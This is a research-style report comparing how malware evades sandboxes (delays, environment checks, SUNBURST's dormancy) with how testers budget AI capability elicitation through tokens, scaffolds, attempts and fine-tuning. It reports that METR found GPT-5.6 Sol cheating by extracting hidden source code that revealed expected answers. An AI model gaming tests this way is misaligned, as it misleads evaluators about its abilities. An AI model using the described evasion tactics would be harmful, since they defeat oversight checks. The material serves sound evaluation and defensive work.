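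The researchers also tested how well one execution represents the others. File names from a single execution were enough to recognise 82% of the same program's executions on average, so a rule based on one sandbox run can miss nearly a fifth of them. With three machines, coverage rose to about 90%, and further machines added little. File locations were less consistent, and it took about seven machines for coverage to level off.

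Malware's behaviour varied less over time than it did between machines. When malware ran again on the same computer a week later, it left out an average of six actions, perhaps because it had already installed its files, and added about one new action. Some programs changed much more. One remote-control tool installed five libraries and one program until mid-March, then began installing seven more libraries and three more programs in April. An analyst would have had to run it again weeks later to see the additions.

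Avllazagaj and colleagues did not measure how often malware does nothing harmful on a given machine, so their percentages are not error rates for negative findings. Their records also contain no network activity. Because they included only programs recorded on at least ten machines, they left out malware aimed at a handful of victims, which is presumably the most selective about where it acts.

### How common evasion is

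Maffia and colleagues list widely varying estimates of how much malware tries to resist analysis. Bayer and colleagues found in 2009 that 0.03% of about 900,000 samples contained techniques aimed specifically at the Anubis sandbox. In 2012, Branco and colleagues reported techniques for detecting virtual machines in 81.4% of 883 samples. Polino and colleagues reported 15.6% in 2017, but looked only for ways of detecting one type of monitoring tool.

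The studies counted different things. Programs that target one particular sandbox are much rarer than programs that check for virtual machines in general, and a program that contains a check may not behave differently because of it. Chen and colleagues (2008) compared behaviour directly and found that 40% of 6,900 samples did less harm under observation. This was mostly a reaction to debuggers, which analysts use to step through a program. Only 4% did less harm in a virtual machine.

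Maffia and colleagues looked for 53 known evasion techniques in malware. They countered those that would have exposed their system, so that samples would keep running and the researchers could see any further checks. They found at least one technique in 32.0% of malware from 2016 and 40.4% of malware from 2020. The share was 42.1% in a separate collection with at most 100 samples per family, and 8.4% in benign programs.

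Even these figures depend on what counts as evasion. The four most common techniques also have ordinary uses, such as finding the mouse pointer to open a menu next to it. Samples that used them behaved the same with and without countermeasures about 92% of the time, so Maffia and colleagues excluded all four. Each appeared in more than a fifth of the samples, and two in more than half, so including them would have produced a much higher figure for evasion. On the other hand, the researchers could not count undocumented techniques.

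Later work hasn't settled on how much malware is evasive. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) found that evasive malware had become only slightly more common over ten years, a 12% increase, while the techniques had changed considerably. Dambra and colleagues cite a range of 40% to 80% for modern malware, as does *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024).

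These percentages don't measure how much malware a sandbox misses. With countermeasures in place, over 98% of the 2020 samples that started in the experiment by Maffia and colleagues went on to show substantial activity. The countermeasures matter because, in nearly three-quarters of the evasive malware, little visible activity came before the first check and most came after the last, so a sandbox that fails a check may miss most of the activity.

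Evasion can also mislead malware detectors trained on sandbox records. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* reports that evasive malware tends to leave short records in a sandbox. A detector trained on sandbox records learned to associate certain record lengths with malware, but this association did not hold in records from users' computers.

### SUNBURST

In 2020, attackers hid a back door in updates for Orion, SolarWinds' software for managing computer networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) named the malware SUNBURST and reported victims in government, consulting, technology and telecoms. The infected updates carried SolarWinds' digital signature, so they might well have earned OPSWAT's "Trusted" label.

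SUNBURST combined all four causes of a quiet run. It stayed dormant for 12 to 14 days after installation. It then stopped if the computer didn't belong to an organisation's network, or if the network's name was on a list that FireEye suspects referred to SolarWinds' internal systems. If it found certain analysis tools, it paused and tried again later. After passing these checks, it only contacted its operators' server and waited. The operators could activate it, leave it waiting or switch it off permanently.

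Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) say in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that they believe SUNBURST's checks helped it escape detection for seven months. SANS (2020), a security training organisation, said the two-week delay in particular "effectively prevents" detection with sandboxes. A sandbox could complete about 10,000 two-minute runs in two weeks, so no operator would wait that long for every file.

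But a two-week run in an ordinary sandbox would probably have found nothing either, because the machine would also have needed to belong to a suitable network and have none of the listed tools running. If a two-week run had met those conditions, an analyst could have recorded the requests to the operators' server, which might have raised suspicion. To learn what the back door could do, the analyst would still have had to examine the code or wait for the operators to send an order.

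### Changing the conditions of a run

The simplest way to counter evasion is to skip delays, as a few of the sandboxes that Küchler and colleagues tested did. The system built by Maffia and colleagues also moved a simulated clock forward to match, so that the program couldn't detect the missing time. This takes little effort, but it only works on malware that waits for time to pass. It doesn't help with malware that waits for a command from an operator or acts only on a bank employee's computer.

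Running a sample in varied environments can trigger more of its behaviour. Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend using at least three differently configured virtual machines, and preferably seven. For the 500,000 malicious files that Kaspersky detects each day, two-minute runs on seven machines each would occupy about 4,900 virtual machines, compared with 700 for one two-minute run per file. A single 14-minute run of each file would also occupy about 4,900. The seven short runs seem a better use of those machines because little new code appeared after the third minute in the 15-minute experiment, although no study cited here compares the two options directly.

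Varying the machine also has limits. Moser and colleagues point out that many changes to the environment do not affect how a program runs, so testing each sample hundreds of times is inefficient. Some triggers, such as an unknown command or an unusual file left by an earlier attack, are almost impossible to hit by chance.

Forcing a program down its other branches avoids this guesswork, but the number of paths can grow exponentially. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions can allow over a billion paths. Küchler and colleagues consider such methods too slow for services that analyse files in bulk. The methods make more sense for a single file that someone has a particular reason to distrust, but a malware author who expects them can write conditions that they cannot solve.

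Code inspection is much faster when it only searches for known functions. Reanimator needed about a quarter of a second per file, on top of the sandbox run that unpacked the program. However, this kind of search can't recognise new functions or well-disguised code.

Defenders also try to remove or counter the signs of analysis one by one. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) uses language models to write rules that help a sandbox get past a sample's checks. For two malware families, the new system succeeded with one sample where all the existing sandboxes in the comparison had failed, but for SmokeLoader, one existing sandbox had 38 successes and the new system had none. An analyst using only one of them would have missed something the other found. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024), who compared published countermeasures with the problems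 analysts face in practice, describe evasive malware as a "daunting challenge".

Running a sample again later tests it on a different date and gives its operators another chance to send a command or an update. Avllazagaj and colleagues suggest waiting three to four weeks before the rerun, but they found that using a second machine usually reveals more than using a second date. The delay is also impractical for a mail filter, which has to decide whether to deliver an attachment before the recipient can open it.

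## What an AI elicitation budget consists of

A sandbox operator can give the run window as one number, such as two minutes, but an AI tester's elicitation budget consists of at least nine quantities: tokens per run, turns (exchanges in which the model writes something and the scaffold replies), independent attempts, feedback on answers, tools and scaffold, prompt development, further training, expert hours, and days of access to the model. Increasing one of these often can't make up for a shortage of another.

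### Waiting and searching

A sandbox operator starts the program and mostly waits, so two competent operators with the same machine and run window should get similar records. An elicitor looks at how the model failed, changes something and tries again. With the same tokens and number of days, one elicitor can get very different results from another by thinking of a better change.

Like malware that activates only when triggered, a capability appears only if the conditions are right and the model then has enough time. A higher token limit gives the model more time but does not create the conditions, which come from better prompts and tools.

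Elicitation is therefore more like forcing a program down its other branches, as Moser and colleagues did, than like letting it run. Their system could list the decisions a program made and work through them one by one, but an elicitor can't list every possible prompt and scaffold because there are practically unlimited numbers of them.

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. METR, a US research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem when it moved to new testing software. It re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some of the others would have needed significant changes to their scaffold (METR, 2026).

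Testers also use the word "elicitation" for different amounts of work. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), it means modifying the scaffold to give the model its best chance. A year earlier, METR had also counted further training as elicitation. A statement that testers "elicited" a model is hard to interpret unless they list what they did.

### What goes into the runs

The token limit determines how long a model can keep working on one attempt, but the amount of work done per token varies. In November 2025, METR allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than it had allowed any model before. The scaffold couldn't request several candidate replies at once through the model's interface, so each action used more tokens than usual. An earlier METR limit was 2 million. According to Sato, a METR staff member, METR originally chose that limit as "high enough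 to not be a bottleneck", though the choice was possibly outdated.

Other testers limit turns or clock time. A turn limit can stop a model that works in many small steps long before it runs out of tokens, and a time limit penalises a model that runs on slow or overloaded computers. McFadyen and colleagues found all these kinds of limit in published evaluations. To compare the evaluations, they sometimes had to estimate from their own runs how many tokens a model would have used when it reached the turn or time limit. They warn that a plateau in a model's results may only reflect such a limit. Their own experiment also capped the reasoning before each reply at 16,000 tokens, even when millions were left in the overall budget.

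Independent attempts are useful because a model's success varies by chance. METR (2024) found large differences between repeated runs, even with identical prompts and the least random setting for the model's replies. It now makes six runs per task, and McFadyen and colleagues made five under each set of conditions.

An evaluator can use the same 100 million tokens for one long attempt or ten short ones. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, every attempt starts at reconnaissance, so ten short attempts may all end before a step that one long attempt would reach. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing tokens among parallel attempts helped most on questions that models answered without tools, and least on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a software project.

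Feedback on whether an answer was right lets the model try something else when it was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task in two ways. In one, they told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other, they told it whether the answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one. The model could submit up to 999 answers either way.

Whether a tester should give feedback depends on what the result is for. An attacker who breaks into a server can see that it worked, so a test that withholds this information from the model would understate the risk. Someone who asks a difficult factual question usually has nobody to check the answer. If the model succeeds after being told that forty guesses were wrong, the test shows that it can find the answer with feedback, but the person asking might have accepted the first wrong answer.

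### What the testers contribute

The scaffold can make more difference than a generous token limit. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it predicts the model will complete half the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but below one hour with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding work. METR couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that Codex suits slightly different work. Testers who relied on the developer's own scaffold could have underestimated the model's time horizon by more than half.

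Prompt development has a hidden cost, because testers can't fairly measure a model on the tasks they used to improve the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contains advice from a group of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. The network recommends three separate sets of tasks:

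- two to five tasks for first experiments
- 70–80% of the tasks for refining prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final measurement, which testers shouldn't look at until they have finished refining

The percentages are only a starting point. They would leave 14 to 21 of the 71 hacking puzzles in AISI's suite for the final measurement. More work on the prompt makes a failure more informative, but a small final set gives the model fewer chances to succeed.

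Further training (fine-tuning) can remove obstacles that prompts can't, such as a model's refusal to do a task it may be able to do. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could train the refusals away, so a tester who leaves them in place may learn little about what a thief could do. Outside testers often can't train the model themselves. METR thought it could probably improve its agents significantly with access to the weights or a more flexible way to fine-tune.

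Experts then have to read the transcripts, and their judgements can change the result more than any token limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. From the same runs, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

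The number of days of access limits the rest of the budget, because each improvement depends on what testers learned from the last round. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a round of about 1,000 runs that should in theory take a day. In practice, the software breaks, tasks need fixing and several people review suspicious runs, so the full process takes at least one to two weeks, and extra computers would shorten only part of it.

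### METR's 2024 guidelines and later practice

Testers can't try everything that users or thieves might try later. METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without having to do all of it:

1. The testers give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available.
2. They run it on a set of practice tasks and sort its failures. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as correcting a bug that cuts off the instructions. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. A "tradeoff" has an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble in others, as when a model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.
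3. They improve the model and scaffold on the practice tasks, then run a separate set of test tasks. If a spurious failure appears there, they fix it and run the task again, or simply count it as a success. Real failures remain failures.
4. They explain why each imperfect run fell short, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

This procedure is designed for the middle of the three claims a negative result can support, *not reachable with this effort*. Its weak point is sorting the failures. METR acknowledged that misclassifying them could lead testers to underestimate or overestimate the model. METR also had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

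METR expected that a small team, once it had some experience, could do this level of elicitation in about a month. It had in mind a budget of a few million dollars for the whole evaluation, with a computing budget for each task of at least twice what a human would cost for the same work.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. If the expert cost $100 an hour, that rule would justify spending $4,000 per attempt. AISI's most expensive run at a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60. The limit for The Last Ones was 100 million tokens, and some models cost more to run, but $4,000 would probably still have paid for a much longer attempt.

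METR has kept the separation between practice and test tasks, but now handles doubtful failures differently. It reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR reported both figures and concluded that the difference didn't affect its assessment of the risk.

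METR also obtained OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. In 2024, the testers were to declare that they knew of no easy improvement. The developer probably knows more about its own model, but it also has an interest in the result. METR did not independently verify the assurance.

Since early 2026, METR has also assessed whole companies at intervals, looking at their internal models, monitoring and incidents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments from February to March and August to October 2026, alongside continued tests of individual models.

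### What testers record

AISI standardised its elicitation work with a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. When testers don't find a capability, the list of failed techniques is useful evidence of how widely they searched.

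AISI also considers whose abilities a test is supposed to represent. Malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computation they can afford.

The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. It also asks them to report the reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it answers) and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. The company that runs the model matters too, because some providers serve a less capable version of the same model. The network sets no minimum for tokens, attempts or expert hours. It regards which items evaluators with limited resources should prioritise as an open question.

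Reports published in 2026 vary in how much they disclose. AISI gave the token limits and the number of attempts for its range tests of Claude Mythos Preview, so a reader can tell under what limits the model failed on Cooling Tower. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes in detail the kinds of access OpenAI provided, but gives neither a token limit nor the length of access.

The choice of reasoning setting has become more important as developers add new settings. According to Zvi's *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on OpenAI's account of the model's safety testing, GPT-5.6 has a higher setting called Max and one above that called Ultra, which lets the model start other agents to help it. A failure at a lower setting is weak evidence of what a user could achieve with Ultra.

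### How long outside testers have access

METR had about ten days to test o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model's performance improved substantially after a little work on the scaffold, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR reported that the model did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. This was sensible, because when a few days of work produce large gains and more seem likely, testers have a lower bound on the model's ability but little basis for an upper one.

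METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a period of similar length, from 16 February to 16 March, but for four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). In 2024, METR had planned roughly four weeks for one evaluation. At its current pace, that leaves time for perhaps two to four rounds of testing.

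The kind of access can matter as much as its length. In the four-company assessment, METR could use each company's most capable internal models and read their full reasoning. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual refusals. A few days with such a version would be more useful than extra weeks with a model that refuses every relevant task.

Testers face no such deadline when a developer releases a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. METR tested that model without the company's involvement, so METR was limited by its own staff and money, while everyone else could keep improving the model for as long as they liked.

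### What people can add to a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much such improvements can add. They looked at tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Since studies of these techniques used different benchmarks, the researchers converted the gains into a common unit:

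*compute-equivalent gain = training computation needed to match the improved model without the technique ÷ training computation of the original model*

A gain of 5 means a developer would have had to use five times as much computation in training to get the same improvement on that benchmark. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was over 20.

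Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which means many more people could afford to improve a model than to train one. Some techniques instead made the model much more expensive to run. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best gave a gain of over 26, but each answer cost about 200 times as much.

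Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' results, often as lower bounds, and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are specific to particular benchmarks. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. The cost estimates leave out human labour, which is a serious omission for anyone planning an elicitation budget.

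The figures are also for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into many models, so adding them again should gain less. McFadyen and colleagues more recently measured the effects of tokens, repeated answers, feedback and parallel attempts separately, and found that which helps most depends on the benchmark. An evaluator therefore can't add a single figure from 2023 to today's score as a safety margin.

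### A language model as a sandbox sample

The malware industry has started to put language models into sandboxes. On 2 September 2026, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) adopted a new version of its guide for comparing sandbox products. *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026) now has a category for products that accept a language model as a sample, either as a file or through an online service.

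Such a sandbox "detonates prompts and observes generations", as they put it. It sends the model a prepared set of prompts, sorts the replies into categories and records any attempt to use a tool, much as a malware sandbox records a program's system calls. It should submit each prompt several times and report all the replies, since a single reply may not be typical. The operator supplies the prompts and decides how many times to submit each one, and AMTSO sets no minimum for the number of prompts or repetitions.

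The new category explicitly excludes measuring capability, assessing the model's overall safety, and trying to get around its safeguards. Miller and colleagues leave questions about capability and safety to AMTSO's AI working group. A sandbox of this kind can run a scripted multi-turn conversation, but the framework doesn't require anyone to study a failure and improve the prompt. If the model does nothing alarming, the operator has learned only how it responded to those prompts at those settings, and a skilled elicitor might still get a different answer from the same model.

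## How measured AI capability rises with the budget

Tokens are the easiest part of an elicitation budget to vary, and during 2026 several groups measured what models gain from more tokens. On hacking tasks in particular, success rates were often still rising when the testers stopped. On some other tasks they levelled off early, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Reading a capability curve

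A capability curve plots measured success against the budget allowed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) argues that evaluators should report such a curve instead of a single score.

Testers don't need separate runs for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run a high cap and noted how many tokens the model had used when it first gave its best answer. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the curve is then:

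*success at budget t = runs that had succeeded by t ÷ all runs*

Suppose a tester makes ten runs with a cap of 50 million tokens, and three succeed, after 1, 8 and 30 million tokens. The measured success rate is 10% from 1 million tokens, 20% from 8 million and 30% from 30 million. If the cap stopped the other seven runs, the tester knows only that they did not succeed within 50 million tokens. One may have been a single step from finishing, and another may have been repeating the same steps without progress.

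Statisticians call such observations censored. The same thing happens when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, because the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Counting the seven runs as failures correctly measures what the model does within 50 million tokens, but 30% is only a lower bound on what it could do with more.

A curve built this way cannot fall, because a run counts as a success from its first correct answer onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. This makes sense for hacking, where an attacker needs to get in only once, but it overstates the model's ability on questions where nobody can tell which of its answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer of each run, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

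The capability curve also has a more useful denominator than malware analysis's relative code coverage, which reaches 100% at the end of every run. If the capability curve levels off at 60%, readers can still see that 40% of the runs failed.

### Hacking tasks that took tens of millions of tokens

In March 2026, AISI and the AI security company Irregular published results from their private hacking tasks. They compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used scaffolds that let a model keep track of a long session.

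Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had usually levelled off early, because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

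Each doubling of the budget still adds as much as the one before, although a curve like this appears to flatten on a graph with a linear horizontal axis. Malware code coverage does flatten early, since nearly all the code that ran in 15 minutes had run within the first minute. A sandbox operator can therefore find a point after which waiting reveals almost no new code. On AISI's tasks, the testers reached their budget cap before reaching such a point.

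AISI attached three caveats to the results:

- They covered only hacking tasks.
- The researchers could not work out how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although newer models did gain more with the same type of scaffold.
- There were enough runs to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus might shift with more data.

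### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues extended the measurements to other fields in June 2026. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The models worked on five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0: 86 tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software projects
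- FrontierMath: 12 problems in advanced mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many disciplines
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, graded against criteria written by doctors

Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without. The researchers added existing AISI data for two more benchmarks, the suite of 71 hacking puzzles (ten models) and The Last Ones (five models). Those runs used a similar set-up with feedback.

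McFadyen and colleagues compared their caps with normal practice by collecting 61 published descriptions of how others had run these benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn limit. Readers of most published scores therefore can't tell whether a failed run had reached a cap.

The table compares the upper end of the typical budget with the study's cap. McFadyen and colleagues report the gains, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows each gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the gains are on a common scale.

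| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

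McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets. This is misleading for Terminal-Bench, because the study's cap was only 37% above the typical budget. Relative to the size of the budget increase, models gained almost as much on Terminal-Bench as on FrontierMath. The gains also varied widely between models, especially on FrontierMath, where the average gain was 11.7 points with a spread of 11.0, measured on only 12 problems.

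To decide whether a curve had flattened, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget:

*remaining growth = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

This gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and any slope below 1 counted as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve is flat by this rule if the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. That standard is demanding, because a Terminal-Bench curve summarises 430 runs and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for it to count as still rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one success is enough.

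By this rule, all six models were still improving at the cap on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten on the hacking puzzles and three of the five on The Last Ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, every curve kept rising past the typical budget, but without feedback only Claude Opus 4.6's was still rising at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

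With feedback, a run stopped when the model gave a fully correct answer, gave essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, or ran out of tokens. A higher cap could have helped only the runs that ran out of tokens, which made up 13.2% of runs on Terminal-Bench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If nothing else about the test had changed, an unlimited budget could have raised success on SWE-Bench Pro by at most 0.3 percentage points. Another 31% of runs on that benchmark failed because the model kept repeating itself, and fixing those runs would require a different prompt or scaffold, or a fresh start.

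Newer models solved more of the tasks on all six benchmarks the researchers analysed this way (they left out The Last Ones, which is a single task). On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. Much of the progress between model generations thus comes from solving harder tasks, often with large budgets. A test with a cap that was high enough for last year's model may therefore miss more of what this year's model can do.

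### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's mid-2026 article expresses the effect of the budget as a change in time horizon, a measure that METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs to complete it. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. It describes how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model takes, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

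AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80%. It estimated that the best models on its hacking puzzles had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. One recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Measured capability rises with the budget because longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. This minimum rose steadily with the time a person needs for the task. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot.

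The Last Ones can serve as a worked example. It represents about 20 hours of expert work, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That comes to 1.5 million tokens per expert hour. If every task needed at least this much, a cap of 2.5 million would have the following effects:

- A 30-minute task needs 750,000 tokens, which leaves plenty for detours and mistakes.
- A 90-minute task needs 2.25 million, so the model succeeds only if almost nothing goes wrong.
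- A 4-hour task needs 6 million, and every run fails, however capable the model is.

The fitted curve would then drop steeply at about an hour and 40 minutes, and the time horizon would mostly reflect the cap. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the drop would move to about 33 hours. A model that fails every 4-hour task under the lower cap might be able to do all of them under the higher one.

Real tasks are less regular, and newer models can need far fewer tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest puzzles in every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. Each puzzle would take an expert at least eight hours, so the model used no more than about 310,000 tokens per expert hour, around a fifth of the figure for The Last Ones.

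The 14-hour estimate is also imprecise, because the longest puzzle in the suite takes 12 hours and AISI had to extend the fitted curve past its data. In May, AISI had said that without the lower cap, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate time horizons at all. The estimate is still good evidence that tests under the low cap greatly understated what the models can do.

A low token cap can also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An estimate of when a model will reach a dangerous level could therefore be much too late if it extrapolates the low-budget trend.

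### Where more tokens added little

METR found that larger budgets helped much less on its software tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt but improved only modestly after the first 5 million. METR judged that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

METR also found that a rising curve can be misleading. Its scaffold reminds a model to submit its work when the tokens are about to run out, which makes some of the curves jump just before the cap. A higher cap might only move that jump to the right.

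In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 showed no clear plateau at its limit of 8 million tokens when run with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. METR measured it again with 32 million, and in preliminary results the time horizon barely changed. So the score at the end of a rising curve is still a lower bound, as AISI maintains, but the true value may be only slightly higher. Running the test again with a higher cap can show whether it is.

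More tokens may also fail to help when the model has chosen a poor approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that try to improve another model by training it. On school-level mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could easily have been chance. The researchers conclude that extra tokens help an agent refine its initial approach but not find a better one. A human elicitor who suggested the right strategy might improve the results more than raising the token cap tenfold would.

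The strongest evidence against longer runs comes from Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They gave ten models one large collection of tools for searching the web, writing code, reasoning and using online services. They then tested five of the models at several budgets, restarting the task from scratch at each one and telling the model to keep working if it tried to finish early. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the beginning. Models often failed tasks that they had solved at a smaller budget.

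This finding does not necessarily contradict the rising curves from AISI, because the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues scored a model's final answer, so continuing could lower the score. In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a correct answer even if the model later abandoned it.

The budgets are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues measured the length of the history in the model's context, which ranged from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens in one search experiment. McFadyen and colleagues counted tokens again each time the model reread them. If a history grows evenly to 128,000 tokens over 50 steps, the model reads about 3.2 million tokens in total, still far less than the 30 million that The Last Ones required. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold also began to replace older history with a summary at 130,000 tokens, just above the maximum length in that search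 experiment.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing history, which appears to interfere with the model's reasoning. When they had two models summarise their progress before each turn, the curves kept the same shape. They did not test methods that shorten the history itself. Their result is a good reason to doubt that simply telling a model to continue will help, but it does not show how well a model can work for tens of millions of tokens with a scaffold designed for that.

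Li and colleagues also defined a plateau differently. In the search experiment, the model Qwen3-235B attempted 189 tasks once at each budget. They counted a budget increase as helpful only if they could be 95% confident that average accuracy had improved. The last increase, from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens, did not pass this test, so they placed the plateau at 112,000. With one attempt per task, a small but real improvement could easily fail. McFadyen and colleagues' rule has the opposite weakness, because one or two lucky late successes can make a flat curve count as rising.

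### Whether a plateau belongs to the model

A model's progress can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 did so because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. In separate results from AISI, the later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts. The first version had finished it in 3 of 10, and AISI found that its average progress was still rising at 100 million tokens.

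A plateau can also come from the test protocol. In single long sessions on HealthBench, all the curves were flat from 16,000 tokens onwards. When McFadyen and colleagues instead divided the 10 million tokens among ten independent attempts, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. The same change raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. The HealthBench plateau was a limit on what one long session could achieve, since a new attempt sometimes produced a better answer.

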